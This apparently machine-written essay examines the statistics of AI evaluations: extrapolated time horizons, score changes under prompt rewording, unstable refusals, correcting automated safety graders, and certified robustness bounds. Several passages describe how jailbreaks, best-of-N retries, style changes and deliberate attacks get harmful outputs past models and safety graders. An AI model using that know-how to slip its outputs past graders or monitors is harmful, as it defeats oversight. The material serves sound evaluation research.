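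On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fitted 50% horizon was 2.5 hours. The bootstrap median was 7.2 hours, and the interval ran from 13 minutes to more than the tasks could measure. The analysts then added ten hypothetical benchmarks with human times from 2 to 96 hours, each with 500 questions, and assumed Astra would fail every question. The estimate fell to about 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour.

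One commenter asked what justified assuming those failures, since the fitted curve evidently didn't predict them. The reply was that a logistic curve is uninformative when the model passes nearly everything, and that Astra does badly on some much shorter puzzles, such as sudoku, so it would be surprising if it could solve a 32-hour problem without any written reasoning. That seems fair, but the answer also depends on how many imaginary benchmarks are added and how long they are. The median is 1.6 hours with a single benchmark at 32 hours, 43 minutes with three at 4, 8 and 16 hours, and 13 minutes with twenty that start at 1 hour, and there is no way to determine by measurement which is right.

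The new interval is narrower only because the bootstrap treats the 5,000 invented failures as if someone had observed them, so it means very little as a measure of sampling error. The analysts call their estimate rough, put it at probably 15 to 40 minutes and say that reliable figures will need longer tasks. Their lower limit is more informative than the upper one because it changes little as benchmarks are added. It lies between 9 and 11 minutes with one to three added benchmarks and is still at least 6 minutes with twenty. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Astra can do several minutes' worth of human thinking without writing it down, but it doesn't rule out several hours' worth.

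METR published its own longer tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present its newest evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and describe the capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. In one of these, AI models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Longer tasks should provide data for the part of the curve that was only extrapolated for Opus 4.6. However, METR has had the fewest measured human times for such tasks, so errors in the task lengths may matter more than before.

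## Rewording the prompt: how far evaluation scores move

METR's checks changed how METR analysed its results. An evaluator can also change the prompt, or the way the model generates its answer, and see how far the score moves. The usual changes are:

- **Wording:** replace words with synonyms, rearrange sentences or have another language model paraphrase the request.
- **Format:** label the answer options with numbers instead of letters, or move the instruction from the end to the start.
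- **Padding:** put spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt.
- **Random seed:** run the same prompt again with a different starting value for the random numbers that decide each next word.
- **Temperature:** adjust how often the model picks a word other than the most probable one. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable.

Nearly any rewording of a prompt will change the score, but so will running the same test twice. An evaluator has to know how much the score varies between identical runs before they can tell how much the rewording changed it.

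### Prediction noise, data noise and paired comparison

In Miller's decomposition, part of a score's variance comes from the choice of questions and the rest from randomness in the answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. By the law of total variance, they add up to the variance of a single result A (1 or 0) on a randomly drawn question x:

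Var(A) = Var(E[A | x]) + E[Var(A | x)].

E[A | x] is the model's long-run success rate on question x, so Var(E[A | x]) is the data variance and E[Var(A | x)] is the prediction variance.

The distinction matters most in comparisons, for instance between one model's results under two wordings. If both wordings use the same questions, the evaluator can subtract the results question by question, and the variance of the difference is

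Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Questions that are hard under one wording are mostly hard under the other, so the covariance is positive and the error shrinks. Pairing reduces data noise because both wordings use the same questions. It can't reduce prediction noise, because the model samples a new answer each time, but averaging several answers per question can.

Wang calculates the gain for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems and the evaluator ignores the pairing, their scores must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

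The same arithmetic applies to the 500 harmful prompts of the running example. Suppose the original wording gets 30 harmful answers and a rewording gets 35. If the two runs are treated as separate samples, their rates differ by 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 1.56 points. If instead the runs are paired, and 25 prompts got a harmful answer both times, 5 only under the original wording and 10 only under the new one, the standard error is √(15 − 5²/500) / 500, or 0.77 points. The 1-point rise could still be noise, but with pairing the evaluator needs only about a quarter as many prompts to detect a shift of a given size.

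Pairing does not reduce the sampling error on the rate itself. A check of whether 6% is safely below 10% must still allow 1.75 points for sampling error.

Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than the data noise left after pairing, so averaging is often worthwhile. All of these results come from tests with right and wrong answers, so refusals may behave differently. When A and B are two runs of the same model on the same prompts, the data noise cancels and the variance of the difference is twice the prediction variance. An evaluator can measure this variance directly and use it as the baseline for judging a rewording.

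### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, ran one of the broadest tests of this kind. They applied 15 changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested two commercial and six open-weight models. The changes fall into four groups:

- **Word-level changes:** typos, split or merged words, extra spaces, and deletion of small words such as "of".
- **Padding:** five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
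- **Added context:** a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrases:** three kinds, all written by GPT-4o.

A change counted as harmless to the meaning if the correct answer stayed the same and the question was still answerable. For the four riskiest word-level changes, a language model checked 2,400 altered questions and found five that failed this test. Some changes are still severe. For example, the default typo setting gives every word a 50% chance of a typo.

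The table shows, for five of the eight models, the drop in average accuracy under the most damaging change in each group.

| Drop in percentage points | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
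| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing did little to lower any model's scores except GPT-5's. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases by a language model may even make questions easier by standardising the wording.

They also split the variance of the results into a part between questions and a part within questions, which arises when a model answers the same question correctly under one version of the prompt and incorrectly under another. The within-question part was roughly half of the total for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each version only once, so this part also includes prediction noise, and they describe it as an upper limit on the effect of the prompts. A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, but with one run per version, their data don't show how often the ranking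 would have changed between two runs of identical prompts.

Each bootstrap sample in the study draws six benchmarks with replacement from the same six, so the intervals show how much the average depends on which benchmarks are included. For GPT-5's word-level drop of 9.3 points, the 95% interval runs from 4.1 to 17.2. The average therefore depends a lot on the choice of benchmarks, but the lower limit is well above zero, so one odd benchmark doesn't explain the drop.

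The bootstrap redraws whole benchmarks but keeps the questions in each one fixed, so the interval omits the error from testing a finite number of questions. It also omits run-to-run noise and doesn't cover changes beyond the fifteen tested. Six benchmarks are far fewer than the usual minimum of about 50 units, and they allow only 462 distinct redraws. The researchers also chose these benchmarks because people use them, not at random from a larger collection. The interval can't be used to predict how often a model will answer harmful requests.

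### Why the highest score minus the lowest is inflated

Many studies summarise sensitivity to wording as a spread, the best score over several wordings minus the worst. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured this spread for ten open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 500 questions from each of five benchmarks in four versions: a plain paraphrase, a reordered instruction, one with three worked examples and one with no explicit instruction. On SST-2, where the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the spread was 8.4 points for Phi-4-mini and 50 points for Mistral 7B, which is almost twice the size. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive on any of the benchmarks.

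The gap between the highest and lowest scores will usually be positive even if wording has no effect. Suppose an evaluator tests four wordings, each on a separate sample of questions, and each score has a standard error of 2 points (about right for 500 questions at 72% accuracy). The highest of four independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest is 1.03 below. Sampling error alone therefore produces an expected gap of 2.06 × 2, or about 4.1 points. The expected gap rises to 5.7 points for eight wordings and 7.5 for twenty, so testing more wordings makes a model look less stable.

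A bootstrap interval around the spread doesn't solve this. Karmakar and Chatterjee give an interval of 5.0 to 12.0 for Phi-4-mini's 8.4-point spread, which excludes zero. But the spread is the highest score minus the lowest, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if all four scores are identical. Each redraw also adds more noise to the data, which pushes the redrawn spreads up. An interval that excludes zero is therefore no evidence that wording matters.

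Karmakar and Chatterjee used the same 500 questions for every wording. This pairing removes part of the inflation, because an unusually hard sample would have lowered all four scores together. Only the variance within questions remains. If that is half of the total variance, as it was for most open-weight models in the previous study, the expected gap falls from 4.1 to about 2.9 points. If it is a quarter, the gap falls to about 2.1.

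To deal with the rest, the evaluator can compare the spread with what chance would produce:

1. For each question, take the four results, one per wording.
2. Shuffle them among the four wordings at random, separately for each question.
3. Compute the four scores again and subtract the lowest from the highest.
4. Repeat several thousand times and see how often the shuffled spread is at least as large as the real one.

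Shuffling preserves differences in difficulty between questions but removes any consistent advantage of one wording over another. If the model answers at a temperature above 0, the evaluator can also run a single wording four times to measure how much the scores vary without rewording.

Karmakar and Chatterjee report neither comparison, but their data allow a rough check. With independent samples and a standard error of 2 points, chance would produce a spread above 7.3 points only 5% of the time. That threshold is too strict for paired data, yet 40 of their 50 spreads exceed it. Noise explains little of a 50-point spread, but it could easily explain all of Mistral 7B's 1.4-point spread on MMLU-Pro, so that figure doesn't show any sensitivity to wording.

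The inflation matters more for safety evaluations with small margins. In the running example, eight rewordings gave between 27 and 35 harmful answers, a spread of 1.6 points. If prediction noise made up about 28% of the variance, which is quite plausible, eight runs of the *same* wording would show the same spread on average.

### Refusals that change from run to run

Unlike the studies above, which measured correct answers, *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured refusals. It tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model received each prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and a language model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

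Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one label over the 20 runs. When only the seed changed, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1. The seed should make no difference at temperature 0, and Larsen attributes the changes there to small numerical differences in the hardware and to inconsistent labelling. For one model, inconsistent labelling alone accounts for at least 9 of the 81 changes. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable.

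The share of prompts that ever change label has the same defect as the highest-minus-lowest spread, because it can rise but never fall as the evaluator adds runs. It is also a poor guide to the overall rate of harmful answers. Labels were least stable at temperature 1, but the rate of full compliance was also lowest there, at 3.0%, perhaps because the responses were less coherent.

Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is insufficient. This is right for a verdict on an individual prompt, because one response from Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1 matched the verdict from repeated sampling only 90.3% of the time. But it is too strong for a rate over hundreds of prompts, because verdict changes in opposite directions largely cancel in the average, and the standard error of a test with one answer per prompt already includes prediction noise.

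Repeated runs also matter because a person who gets a refusal can try again. The two hypothetical models described earlier both have a harmful-answer rate of 6%, which is 4 points below a 10% threshold for single answers. The first always complies with the same 30 prompts and never with the rest, so its rate is still 6% after 20 attempts per prompt. The second has a 6% chance of complying on every attempt, so after 20 attempts it will have complied at least once with about 71% of the prompts (1 − 0.94²⁰ = 0.71). If the threshold is meant to cover persistent users, the evaluator has to count prompts that get at least one harmful answer in a stated number of attempts.

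*Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) varied the wording of prompts, which Larsen did not, and measured a different safety outcome. It used a language model to rewrite patients' online medical questions as neutral clinical descriptions with the same medical content. Across several leading models, the rewriting made the lists of possible diagnoses shorter and more plausible, but the lists also missed more of the conditions that a doctor must not overlook. An evaluator who scored only plausibility would have concluded that the neutral wording was better. The shift went the same way across the models, so it doesn't look like noise, and it shows that results can be stable on one measure but not on another. Neither study shows how refusal rates change when someone paraphrases a harmful request.

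### How much of the movement comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to rewording comes from the scoring rather than the models. Many scoring programs accept only an exact answer format, or ignore the written answer and check which option the model rates as most probable. A rewording can lead a model to phrase a correct answer differently, and the program then marks it wrong.

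The study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Google's Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. When another language model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for these scores. Twelve scores spanning 17 points must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5, so one figure is wrong. A range of 1.7 would fit.) Switching to the model judge also raised the average rank correlation between templates for the four open-weight models from 0.30 to 0.92.

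There is good independent evidence that some score changes come from failures to extract the model's answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested a fifth prompt version that asked the model to think step by step, while their program looked for the answer in the first character of the response. Average accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 80% to 14%. Searching the same responses for the final answer brought it back to 76%, and they left this version out of their spreads for that reason. Some of the remaining spreads look suspicious too. One model's spread of 91.6 points on SST-2 means that its worst score was at most 8.4%, on a task where guessing gives about 50%. It is more likely that the program failed to recognise the answers than that the model misjudged nearly every review. The padding result for Llama 3.1 8B raises the same doubt, because with worked examples in the prompt, adding quotation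 marks lowered its accuracy to 10.7%, well below what guessing would give.

But scoring doesn't explain all of the variation. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions per benchmark. For 27% of the questions, answers were right under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest of the multiple-choice sets, the share was 48%. The average scores were stable because these changes cancelled out. In one analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues excluded every question for which their program couldn't extract an answer, and typos, deleted words and extra spaces still lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2%.

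The counterclaim therefore seems right about the most dramatic figures and about average scores under ordinary paraphrases. It is much weaker for individual questions and for damaged text. It also does little to make a reported safety margin more reliable, because scoring errors change the measured rate just as changes in the model's behaviour do. Harmful answers are usually free text, so the grader is often already a language model, and its labels can depend on how its own instructions are worded. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) offers a benchmark for this problem.

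### Why an observed spread is not a bound

With 500 independent prompts, the running example has 2.25 points left after the sampling allowance, so any rewording that raises the true rate by more than that overturns the finding. The accuracy studies don't show how likely this is. A harmful-answer rate of 6% may well move less than an accuracy of 75%, because few prompts are near the threshold between a refusal and a harmful answer.

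Subtracting the observed spread of the eight rewordings doesn't account for a ninth that might be worse. Even if the evaluator drew all nine at random from the perturbation set, the ninth would have a 1 in 9 chance of giving a higher rate than any of the others. The evaluator would need to test 19 rewordings to reduce that chance to 5% for the next one, and still wouldn't know how much higher its rate might be.

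In practice, evaluators mostly use paraphrases from a language model rather than random draws. These paraphrases tend to be tidy, while an attacker can combine changes. Romanou and colleagues tried pairs of changes on Qwen3 8B, and some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either change alone. The order of the two changes also mattered, so testing each change on its own would not have covered the pairs.

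The evaluator can correct for noise in an observed spread by choosing the worst wording on half of the prompts and measuring its rate on the other half. More testing of the same kind is only of limited help with untried wordings. Turning the spread into a perturbation bound requires either a proof or an assumption that the evaluator states openly.

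## When the automatic grader makes mistakes

The 6% in the running example is the share of answers that the grader labelled harmful, though so far we have treated it as the model's rate of harmful answers. A grader misses some harmful answers, which lowers the measured rate, and flags some harmless ones, which raises it. An attack success rate (the share of harmful requests or attacks that get a harmful answer or action) has the same problem whenever a program judges which attacks succeeded.

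The evaluator needs a calibration set to measure the grader's errors, because neither a bootstrap nor a larger test reveals them. A calibration set is a collection of outputs that both people and the grader have labelled.

### Correcting the observed rate

Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it passes. If the true rate of harmful outputs is θ, the flags consist of correctly flagged harmful outputs plus false alarms:

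observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

With a sensitivity of 0.80, a specificity of 0.97 and an observed harmful rate of 6%, the corrected rate is 0.03 / 0.77, or 3.9%. That means about 20 of the 500 answers are harmful, and the grader flags 16 of them. It also flags 14 of the 480 harmless answers, so nearly half of its 30 flags are false alarms.

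The table repeats the calculation for other graders, using independent prompts, the 10% threshold and the same perturbation bound of 1.5 points. We assume this bound also holds for the corrected rate. The sampling allowance grows because the correction also divides the sampling error by the denominator.

| Sensitivity / specificity | Corrected rate | Raw margin | Sampling allowance | Reported margin |
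| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 / 1.00 | 6.0% | 4.00 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 / 0.97 | 3.9% | 6.10 | 2.27 | 2.33 |
| 0.80 / 0.99 | 6.3% | 3.67 | 2.21 | −0.04 |
| 0.50 / 0.99 | 10.2% | −0.20 | 3.57 | −5.27 |

A grader that misses half of the harmful answers makes a model that is over the threshold appear to be under it. The difference between a specificity of 0.97 and one of 0.99 is less obvious but also determines whether the finding holds. Harmless answers outnumber harmful ones by about 15 to 1 here, so a one-point error in specificity changes the corrected rate about 15 times as much as a one-point error in sensitivity.

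The formula can also give impossible results. If the observed rate were 2% and the specificity 0.97, the corrected rate would be −1.3%. That would mean either that the test happened to contain fewer false alarms than expected or that the specificity was wrong.

### Redrawing the test and calibration sets together

The table assumes that the evaluator knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity exactly. In practice they come from a finite calibration set. Suppose people have labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless outputs, and the grader flags 80 of the harmful ones and 1 of the harmless ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, includes this uncertainty by bootstrapping both sets. For the running example the procedure is:

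1. Draw 500 test results with replacement and compute the observed rate.
2. Separately, draw 100 harmful and 100 harmless calibration outputs with replacement, and compute the sensitivity and specificity.
3. Put the three numbers into the correction formula.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the 95th percentile of the corrected rates.

The redraws have to match how the evaluator collected the data. If the test prompts come from templates, step 1 redraws whole templates. If the calibration set is a random sample of outputs, with no fixed number of harmful ones, step 2 redraws the sample as a whole.

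The 95th percentile here is about 9.2%, so the allowance is 2.9 points and the reported margin is 3.67 − 2.9 − 1.5, or about −0.7. An evaluator who corrected the rate but kept the original allowance of 1.75 would have reported +0.42 and concluded that the model was below the threshold.

Lee and colleagues use a formula instead of a bootstrap. If p is the observed rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, with n test outputs, m₀ harmless calibration outputs and m₁ harmful ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

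[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)².

This gives an allowance of 3.0 points, close to the bootstrap's 2.9. In the same calculation, the 100 harmless calibration outputs account for 42% of the variance and the 100 harmful ones for only 3%. Under the paper's rule for dividing a fixed number of labels, this evaluator should collect about 3.5 harmless outputs for every harmful one.

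The bootstrap is unreliable when the calibration set contains very few mistakes. With one false alarm in 100, over a third of the redraws contain none. If the grader had made no false alarms, every redraw would give a specificity of exactly 1, and the bootstrap would show no uncertainty. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each half of the calibration set, so that 100 correct out of 100 counts as 101 out of 102.

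In their simulations, with a grader sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at the few true rates where false positives and false negatives cancel.

Since the method needs human labels anyway, an evaluator might do better to label a random sample of the test outputs by hand and ignore the grader. Lee and colleagues worked out when hand labeling alone is more precise. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, it was more precise than using any of the seven graders they tried. When harmful answers are rare, the grader's specificity matters most. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, their formulas imply that correcting the grader's results on a very large test gives about half the variance of using the same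 number of human labels alone. With a specificity of 0.97, the correction gives about one and a half times the variance, so hand labeling alone is more precise.

### When the calibration set doesn't match the test

The correction works even if the calibration set has a much larger share of harmful outputs than the test set, so the evaluator can add as many of these rare outputs as needed. But the grader's sensitivity and specificity must be the same in both sets, and there is good evidence that for safety graders they often aren't.

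Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, changed the style of model outputs and found that the share of harmful outputs a grader missed rose by up to 0.24 on the same dataset. If the running example's sensitivity fell by that much, from 0.80 to 0.56, an observed 6% would correspond to a true rate of 9.1% instead of 6.3%. Subtracting this 2.8-point difference as well would leave no margin. Another style could be worse, since 0.24 is only the largest increase they observed. When they attacked the graders deliberately, some graders marked every harmful output as safe, and no correction can recover the true rate from such labels.

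*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety graders with 6,642 human labels on outputs from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. Accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic, and the paper describes it as on average only slightly better than a coin flip. That is probably too pessimistic for ordinary use, because the human labellers saw only outputs that yet another grader had already flagged. The sample therefore leaves out most plain refusals, which are easy to grade. It does show how unreliable a flag can be: according to the paper's counts, people judged only 1,437 of the flagged outputs, or 22%, to be harmful. (The paper prints 78% next to that count and seems to have swapped the two percentages.)

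False alarms matter even more when an attacker tries many times. The best-of-N attack generates many variations of a request and keeps the output that a grader rates as most harmful, so it also selects for the grader's mistakes. If a model never gives a harmful answer, but the grader has a specificity of 0.99 and its false alarms are independent, 20 attempts per prompt will produce at least one flag on about 18% of prompts (1 − 0.99²⁰). The model would then appear to be well above a 10% threshold.

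*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the attack success rate by the grader's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. This removes the false alarms but ignores the harmful outputs that the grader missed. If the grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, the adjustment lowers the observed 6% to 5.1%, although the true rate is 6.3%. This is a problem for an evaluator trying to show that a model is safe, because the adjustment makes the model look safer than it is.

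Grader errors can also distort comparisons between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a study of one jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. With a rule-based grader, the jailbreak's measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the grader, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the ranking.

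Calibrating a grader once and reusing the result for every new model saves money on human labels, but it can make comparisons between models less accurate. Fiedler tested this on accuracy scores instead of harmfulness. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but one grader's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting those labels with one calibration set for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points, which excluded the true difference. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers: its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by this quantity, so when it is small, even a slight mismatch between calibration and test causes a large error.

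Fiedler recommends reporting this quantity for each model, with an interval, before sharing a calibration set. The check is useful, but passing it doesn't guarantee that the shared correction will be accurate. On the maths questions, the two models showed no clear difference in this quantity, yet the shared correction produced a gap of 8.9 points when the true gap was 0.3.

An alternative called PPI++ needs human labels for each model. It starts from the average of those labels and uses the grader only to make that average more precise, so a poor grader gets little weight. It did best in Fiedler's tests, but it still estimated Gemma's biology lead at 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true lead of 4.8. In safety evaluations, a new model or a new kind of attack therefore needs its own human labels. An evaluator who reuses old labels is assuming that the error rates haven't changed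 and should say so.

### Rewording the grader's instructions

The JudgeSense benchmark measures how often a grader's labels change when someone rewrites its instructions. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 graders on 880 items from four tasks: deciding whether a statement is true, rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, and two kinds of choice between a pair of texts. Each grader judged each item twice under each of two wordings of the instruction. Sensitivity to wording is the agreement between a grader's labels under the two wordings minus its agreement with itself on identical prompts.

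Rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 percentage points for coherence, 5.7 for true-or-false statements, and 4.5 and 3.4 for the paired choices. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat drops under 2 points as negligible, a tolerance they set after seeing the first grader's results. Because graders from the same company tend to share weaknesses, the analysis treats each company as one cluster. With this clustering, only the drops for coherence and true-or-false statements are clearly above the tolerance.

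The study has 98 results, each for one grader on one task. Bellibatlu and colleagues set aside 11 because the grader agreed with itself less than 90% of the time. Such an inconsistent grader looks insensitive to wording because there is little agreement left for rewording to reduce. Of the remaining 87 results, 36 came from too few items to reliably detect an effect as small as the one they showed, so a near-zero loss of agreement in any of those 36 is not evidence that the grader is stable.

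An earlier version of JudgeSense reported no meaningful effect of wording on true-or-false statements, based on three graders from one company. JudgeSense has since withdrawn that claim. In the new data, only four of the 24 graders with usable results on that task are within the tolerance. The narrow choice of graders may not have been the only cause, because the same three graders now lose between 3.0 and 4.4 points. The old test items were also faulty, and the new version replaced them.

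None of the four tasks involves labelling harm. If 5.7% of the 500 labels in the running example changed, that would be about 28, almost as many as the 30 flags. The real number is probably lower, since most answers to harmful prompts are clear refusals. JudgeSense also doesn't show whether the changes would cancel out or all raise the rate, and a grader that makes the same mistakes under both wordings gets a perfect score. To find out how a new wording affects the margin, an evaluator has to rerun the calibration set and recompute the sensitivity and specificity.

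### Why random errors are a weak test

A less laborious way to test the effect of grader error is to add mistakes at random and see whether the result changes. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this with a defence for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as email. Before each step, the defence samples 200 candidate outputs, gives each a risk score and blocks the step if the highest scores exceed a budget. According to the paper's text, randomly changing 10% of the scores raised the attack success rate from 35.98% to 36.34%. The accompanying table gives 45.15% and 45.61% for what appears to be the same experiment, and 45.15% matches the paper's main results. The relative increase is about 1% with either pair of figures.

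Pan and colleagues conclude that the defence is robust to mistakes by its evaluator. Their check altered the scores the defence uses, not the output of the program that counts successful attacks, so it doesn't address errors in the attack success rate. The defence's performance without an attack also fell from 63.63% to 59.37%, which they don't mention when discussing the result.

If they had instead flipped 10% of the labels that count successful attacks, a rate of 45% would have become about 46%, because near 50% the flips in the two directions almost cancel. The same flips would turn a rate of 6% into 14.8%. A check at a high attack success rate therefore gives little reassurance about a low one. But errors like these are easy to correct, because the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 on every kind of output. The formula turns 14.8% back into 6%.

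Random errors are also unlikely to get a dangerous action past this defence, since they would have to lower nearly all of the highest scores at once. A grader that misses a certain kind of danger does lower them together, because it makes the same mistake on all 200 candidates. Both Eiras and colleagues and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found errors of this type, which depend on the style of the output or the kind of attack. A harder test would alter scores for only one type of action, for instance by lowering the risk score of every outgoing email, and report the attack success rate for that type separately.

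## Certified radius: a robustness bound that includes sampling error

Testing eight rewordings can't rule out that a ninth would overturn the finding. Ruling that out requires a perturbation bound, and nobody knows how to prove a useful one directly for a large neural network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoids this problem for image classifiers by adding random noise to an image many times, classifying each noisy copy with the network and taking the most common label. The paper proves a bound for this vote that requires no knowledge of how the network works and includes the sampling error from using a finite number of copies.

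### Voting over noisy copies

The network on its own is the base classifier, and the vote over its noisy copies is the smoothed classifier. To certify one image, the evaluator goes through these steps:

1. Choose a noise level σ. A noisy copy is the image with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label, A.
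3. Classify n new noisy copies and count the votes for A. (Counting the first 100 again would favour a label that had been lucky.)
4. Use the exact binomial bound to compute p, a lower limit on the true share of noisy copies that get label A. The limit may be too high with probability at most α.
5. If p is not above one half, abstain.
6. Otherwise, report label A with the certified radius R = σ Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

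With probability at least 1 − α, no image change smaller than R alters the smoothed classifier's label. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

The proof looks for the worst network that fits the vote count. If someone shifts the image by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies shifts by r as well. The evaluator knows only that the network gives label A to at least a share p of the original cloud. The shift does the most damage if all the network's other labels lie on the side the cloud is moving towards. Cohen and colleagues show that in this worst case the share of A votes after the shift is

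Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

which stays above one half as long as r is smaller than σ Φ⁻¹(p). A network this bad could exist, so nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote count alone.

Suppose 99,000 of 100,000 copies vote for A, with an α of 0.001 and a σ of 0.5. The threshold is a vote share of 50%, so the raw margin is 49 percentage points. The lower limit p is about 98.9%, which makes the sampling allowance 0.1 points. For a shift of 0.5, the formula guarantees a share of 90.2%, so the perturbation bound is 8.7 points and the reported margin is 40.2. For a shift of 1, the bound is 37.5 points and the margin is 11.4. The margin reaches zero at a shift of about 1.15, which is the certified radius. In the earlier examples, the evaluator fixed the perturbation set and computed the margin, but here the evaluator computes how large the set can be before the margin reaches zero.

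### How the number of samples limits the radius

Sampling error costs very little in this example, since the radius without it would be 1.16. It matters much more when the vote is unanimous. If all n copies get label A, the lower limit is α^(1/n), which is below 1 for any finite n. The network might give that label to every possible image, in which case the true radius is infinite, but the evaluator can't certify more than this:

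| Copies, all voting for A | Lower limit p | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Ten times as many copies add only about 0.3 to the radius. More noise raises the limit faster, because R is proportional to σ, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, accuracy without any guarantee was 67% at a σ of 0.25 and 44% at a σ of 1. Cohen and colleagues could label correctly and certify 49% of the photographs at a radius of 0.5, 37% at a radius of 1 and 12% at a radius of 3. (They also give 19% at a radius of 2 with a σ of 0.5. That σ looks like a misprint, since 100,000 copies can't certify more than 1.91 at that noise level.)

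These radii are small. A radius of 1 covers changing one pixel value from black to white, or changing 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps out of 255. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds.

The error level α covers only the random noise added to a single image. The 49% is estimated from 500 photographs, so it also has a standard error of about 2.2 points. An evaluator would need to include that error in any claim about photographs in general.

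A deployed system would normally use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of the photographs because the vote was too close. The guarantee rules out a wrong label, but an attacker can still cause abstentions with a change just inside the certified radius, which may leave label A with only slightly more than half of the votes. The evaluator can allow for this by requiring a larger majority. In the example above, requiring 60% of the votes instead of 50% lowers the radius from 1.15 to 1.02.

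### Swapped, inserted and deleted tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Numerical noise can't be added to a word, so smoothing for text needs another kind of noise. One option is to hide each token independently with probability β. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the resulting bound, which is simpler than the one for images. If someone swaps d tokens for others, all d positions are hidden in a share β^d of the noisy copies, and those copies look the same whether they come from the original text or the altered one. The model's votes on all the remaining copies could change, so the vote share can fall by at most 1 − β^d.

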